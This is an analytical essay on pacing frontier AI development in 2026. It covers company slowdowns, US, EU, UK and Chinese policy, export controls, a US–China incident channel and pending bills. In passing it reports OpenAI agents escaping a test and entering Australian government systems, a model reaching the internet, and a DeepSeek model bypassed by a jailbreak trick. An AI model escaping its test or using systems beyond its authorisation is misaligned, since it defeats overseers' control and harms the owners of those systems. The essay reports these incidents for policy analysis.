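At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down without a new incident prompting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a measured pace at the frontier. It also announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour.

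The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend it if the work isn't finished by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only weeks earlier, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The pause is less costly for the company because those models are new.

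Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. But the delay applies to the start of pretraining, and a company can make up lost time by shortening later stages or buying more chips. Nobody can tell how much later the next model will be until it is released.

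Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, so that people can study it first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats Reuters's observation that the company's own wait is far shorter than the one it wants for everybody.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each model takes 90 days to build with the full help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16 percent, a 60-day wait by 67 percent, and a 90-day wait by 100 percent. These figures exaggerate the effect because older models could go on helping, but they show how much less delay Anthropic has accepted alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. One would expect this from a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from a company that wanted credit for restraint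 while giving up little.

### Who would gain from slower rules

Critics have long suspected that large companies ask for regulation because it keeps smaller ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says rules for frontier developers favour companies with many lawyers and help them block later competitors. He also objects that Amodei, for all his thought about controlling AI, ignores how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

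Amodei's proposals apply to frontier developers, so most of them would not cover a small company that builds on other people's models. The objection is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate it, and a limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve their lead. The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay. Alberto mentions the possibility that the essay was marketing for the sale, but he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

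The proposal could be right even if the motive behind it is selfish. Company heads are also selfish in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where racing can leave every firm worse off. The motive matters more for the details of the proposal, because a company that wanted protection from competitors would favour rules that are expensive to comply with but easy for it to meet, such as paperwork, over limits on how fast it could develop AI.

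Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a halt is impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices oblige others to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the strategy is not worth that acceleration, because he thinks the "top" the companies are racing towards is still far from safe enough.

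### Before an incident or after it

The table lists the slowdowns in the order in which the companies disclosed them.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it | Length | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be dangerous | Two weeks | "Significant" costs and delays from the tighter security, no amount |
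| OpenAI holds its largest training run | The same | Until 28 August | Included above |
| Anthropic stops outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training | Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several weeks | None |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training | A model reaches the internet | 11 days | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI still cited it on 18 November | None |
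| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | None |

Most of the slowdowns followed an incident. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. OpenAI's hold on its largest run is a partial exception, since it also reflected what Astra might be able to do. Anthropic's November delay is the best example of a company slowing down in advance, but it came after months of incidents across the industry. None of the cases shows a company accepting a delay of this size before anything had gone wrong.

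The companies had already spent money on safety before July. OpenAI had monitored its riskiest work, and Anthropic had built its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. After July, the companies changed how much delay they would accept.

Rivals copied procedures more readily than delays. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its first Responsible Scaling Policy within months. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access, though on weaker terms. Google was releasing models while Anthropic postponed one. Publishing a procedure puts a company at little disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt it, but every week of delay helps a rival that keeps going. In Gan's model, too, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule.

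There is no good evidence yet that any firm lost ground by slowing down. OpenAI's two timed pauses add up to 25 days, and it still released GPT-6 Astra between them. Google says its November model ranks first on an index of coding agents, but it might have reached that position even if its rivals had not paused. Anthropic's share price had fallen below its first sale price of $83 the week before Amodei's second essay. After the news of the delay, it rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading. Investors may have liked the caution or expected the law to slow all firms. A share price after a week or so of trading is also a poor measure of technical progress.

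### What the companies' accounts leave open

OpenAI's eleven-day pause might have been long enough to repair its systems, or it might have been only as long as the company felt it could pause. The public can't tell which without knowing how long OpenAI's engineers had asked for and what would have happened if its rivals had been a year behind instead of a few months.

Too much also changed at once for the dates to settle the matter. Between July and November, the models became better at hacking, incidents became public, researchers resigned in protest, Anthropic prepared and completed its share sale, and the Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Any of these could lead a company to slow down, or at least to announce that it had. Anthropic's stated reasons for rewriting its policy in February are just as hard to separate, because any one of them might have been enough. It said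 that its measurements were ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to provide alone.

The companies also decide which cases to report. OpenAI's account of its September pause explains the weaknesses the company found and how it repaired them, but the company has little reason to describe delays that its managers considered and rejected. A company that shortened a safety test to keep a release date would be unlikely to announce it, so the public hears more about pauses than about shortcuts.

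## What governments did: speed, oversight and talks between rivals in 2025 and 2026

A government can make a developer report shortcuts it would rather not disclose, and can impose the same limit on every company in its territory. In 2025 and 2026 the main governments asked developers for more testing, reporting and auditing, but none limited how fast companies could develop AI.

### Washington puts dominance first

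The United States put technological dominance ahead of oversight. The foreword to the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), published in July, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. On his first day back in office that January, President Donald Trump had revoked an order by President Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

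Trump restored part of that system on a voluntary basis on 2 June 2026. His order sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems, directs federal agencies to improve their defences, and invites developers to submit their most capable models for review before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding the tests were or whether a bad result would have any consequence.

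The administration also used powers it had not put in writing. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those decisions. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

This informal control may discourage racing more than the published policy does, because a company earns less from a new model if the government restricts who can buy it. But companies cannot plan around unpublished rules, and officials could use the same discretion to favour one developer over another.

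### Four layers and no penalty

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
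- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any faults.

The accord adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and names no common auditor or standard testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text allows that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

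The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same January date.

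Audits may well prevent accidents. Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company had missed. But detection discourages racing only if a penalty follows, and the accord's only penalty is embarrassment. It also contains no promise about speed that an auditor could check, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race.

In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports would provide some of the information missing from companies' own accounts.

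### What the states may require

State governments moved earlier than Congress. In 2025 California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

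The administration has tried to stop other states from following. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

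A federal law could have the same effect. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by two House members in July, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the two, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. The difference matters for racing because a company tends to apply the strictest rule in a large market everywhere, instead of building separate models for each state. Trahan's version would preserve this pressure from stricter state laws, which the July bill would have removed.

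### Chips as a way to buy time

Export controls serve both of Washington's aims. They keep China behind, and a longer lead gives American developers time they could use to work on safety.

The policy has been too unsteady to guarantee that time. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

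On 16 November the department tried to close another gap, which let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in the same week Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

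The controls also lead to some monitoring. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Such records resemble the chip tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues want, and inspectors could use them if the two countries ever agreed to limit computing power.

Whether export controls reduce racing depends on what the leader does with the extra time they give it. In Gan's model of two states, a pause never holds if the follower has as much compute as the leader, so limiting China's chips could make a pause possible. But the controls don't require American companies to slow down. They also give China a reason to build its own chips faster and to hide how many it has. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

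### European fines and British tests

The European Union has more legal power over frontier developers than the United States or Britain does. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

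A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk €1.5 billion, which gives it a financial reason to do safety work that it might otherwise neglect in a race. But the Act does not limit how fast a company can move if it fulfils its duties. A developer that finds those duties too slow can also release its model later in Europe than elsewhere, leaving European customers to wait while the race continues.

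Britain has no frontier AI law. It relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests models that developers choose to share. The weakness of that arrangement became clear in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models first (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a newspaper report that the administration had dropped its request by 11 October.

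The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it shows that a foreign government can interrupt monitoring that depends on invitations. It could also have hurt the United States, because its own testing centre has a much smaller budget. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, and plans to make this the main subject of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

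### What Beijing asks for

Chinese leaders call for AI safety and oppose American chip controls. President Xi Jinping said when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported the remarks in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

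China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules mainly cover the content of answers and set no limit on capability.

Evidence about safety work inside Chinese companies comes largely from their rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and that none had published any for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests by the American government's centre, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

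Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Washington to restrict them further. Laboratories may also run tests they do not publish. The DeepSeek result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that at least one leading Chinese company released a model with weak safeguards, despite what its government says about human control.

### A line for emergencies

In late September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese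 statement does not use it.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US and Chinese officials would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that each country could alert the other to a serious incident (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one was sent (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

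A channel between Washington and Beijing could have been useful in the summer of 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists two Australian systems that OpenAI's agents entered, a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack. A prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation, provided Chinese officials believed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency, which would make such an explanation more credible.

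But the channel carries only what the sender decides to report. Neither country can use it to verify a promise, and neither has promised to slow down. A government that has lost control of a system may also stay silent, because a warning would reveal to its rival that the system exists and what it can do.

The Shenzhen meeting may have added one commitment. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the state news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's general call for human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

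By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue's promised November session had taken place. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), thinks Xi aimed to prolong the talks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

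### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Without an agreement, the American government has to decide how much it can slow its own companies without falling behind. Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, argues that it can slow them and stay ahead. The United States leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI compute, which he considers the more important advantage. Under his proposal, the government could cap the compute that companies use for research while letting them continue to serve customers.

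He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. This fits the square-root rule in Gan's model, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The American laboratory could then match its counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its own compute (1/3.5). With 57 percent, it could still pull slowly ahead and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

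The calculation for whole countries is similar. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes American research is one joint effort. If three American companies each spent half a unit, the United States would have 7.5 units left, still 15 times as much as China.

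Parrack also thinks that slower research may cause little delay overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and steadier work might have avoided some of that loss. Extra time would also let companies secure their models. A lead is of little use if a rival can steal it overnight, and he does not think the companies are on course to keep out a determined state.

He considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the United States could not, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The table applies the square-root rule to the first two. Its last three rows are invented examples in which China has a single national project and the American total is divided equally among companies.

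| Situation | Compute of one American company, relative to the Chinese project | Relative research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate for leading laboratories | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| China pools its compute, four American companies | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| China pools its compute, nine American companies | 1 | 1 |
| Four American companies, and China's compute triples | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Pooling alone leaves four American companies comfortably ahead, but if export controls also failed, each of them would fall behind. The case for pacing therefore depends on keeping the controls in place.

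An accidental loss of the lead is harder to quantify because, as Arnold warned, a rival's better algorithms are harder to see than its chips. A country needs to know how fast its rival is moving if it wants to move no faster than necessary, so pacing would require more spending on monitoring China.

Pacing can also fail to make the world much safer, even when the leader keeps its lead. In Gan's model with a foreign follower, the leader can stay ahead with very little research, which supports Parrack's point about cost. But the follower keeps racing, so the risk of a catastrophe falls only slightly.

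### Defending the lead

Anthropic's May paper gives priority to keeping the American lead over China. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and says that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper proposes stopping chip smuggling, closing off access to foreign data centres and punishing distillation attacks, in which a developer secretly collects another company's model outputs to train its own model. It cites a projection that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

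Part of Anthropic's case is that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies release models before they have taken prudent precautions and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also predicts less safety in close races. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead.

The paper does not say how far American companies would let their lead shrink for the sake of caution. In its favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028. Amodei's essay four months later called for slower development, but a government could adopt every measure in the May paper and still leave American companies racing one another.

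In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) attacks the use of such security arguments against regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, for instance, warned that America might otherwise lose to China. The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

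Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation severely slows innovation, and moving faster makes the country safer. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. On the second, he draws partly on research showing that environmental rules often cost industry less than companies had feared. On the third, he argues that weaker oversight makes dangerous tools available to adversaries too.

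The last argument is the most persuasive, particularly after the incidents of 2026. The evidence from environmental rules is weaker, because a car maker that launched a few months late did not risk losing the whole market. Anthropic attributes the shrinking gap to smuggled chips and distillation, which better enforcement could reduce, while Abiri thinks that software capabilities spread quickly by nature. If he is right, the United States cannot secure the lasting lead Anthropic hopes for, or count on having a lead to use as Parrack proposes.

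### Preparing without deciding

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They therefore recommend measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. The recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy.

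They want faster development of verification tools and technology that helps society recover from disruptions caused by AI. They also want a longer American lead over China, to gain more time and bargaining power.

Their first recommendation is that companies publish more about how far they have automated their research. They want Congress to require only some of this, including disclosure of risk management and incidents. They think publishing most general technical information would not help China much, because leading companies in both countries are already familiar with it.

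If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define the threshold at which automated research becomes dangerous. A company that passed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would weaken the incentive to race, because the first company to reach the threshold would also be the first to face pressure to change course. The approach would work only if companies could not hide how close they were to the threshold, which is why transparency comes first on the list.

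### Rules that would reach speed itself

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and three bills now propose a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

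SAFE is the only one of the three that deals with pacing directly. The government's testing centre could make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models. It could also require human oversight of AI research. Most of these powers would take effect only after 18 months, as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's model of the race.

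Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Two members of Congress introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. It might not have applied to the break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and the model had not been released.

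| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | Voluntary | Little, unless officials restrict access to a model |
| White House Accord | Signed, first deadline 31 December | None directly |
| EU AI Act | In force | Makes neglect of safety expensive, sets no limit on speed |
| Export controls | In force, tightened in November | Slow Chinese developers, leave American ones free to race |
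| US–China incident channel | Agreed, details unpublished | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Threatens a slowdown after some incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Could limit speed and make harm more expensive |

The liability rules in SAFE and the fines in the EU would reduce the hazard externality by making companies pay for more of the danger they create. Only a shared speed limit would stop companies from gaining by getting ahead of one another. Neither remedy would bind China, and in Gan's model a safety rule in the leading country alone can raise global risk. An American speed limit would therefore need either a large enough lead or a verified agreement with Beijing, and the incident channel is still far from such an agreement.

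Congress may not pass any of these bills. Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto, but SAFE has only one Republican sponsor.
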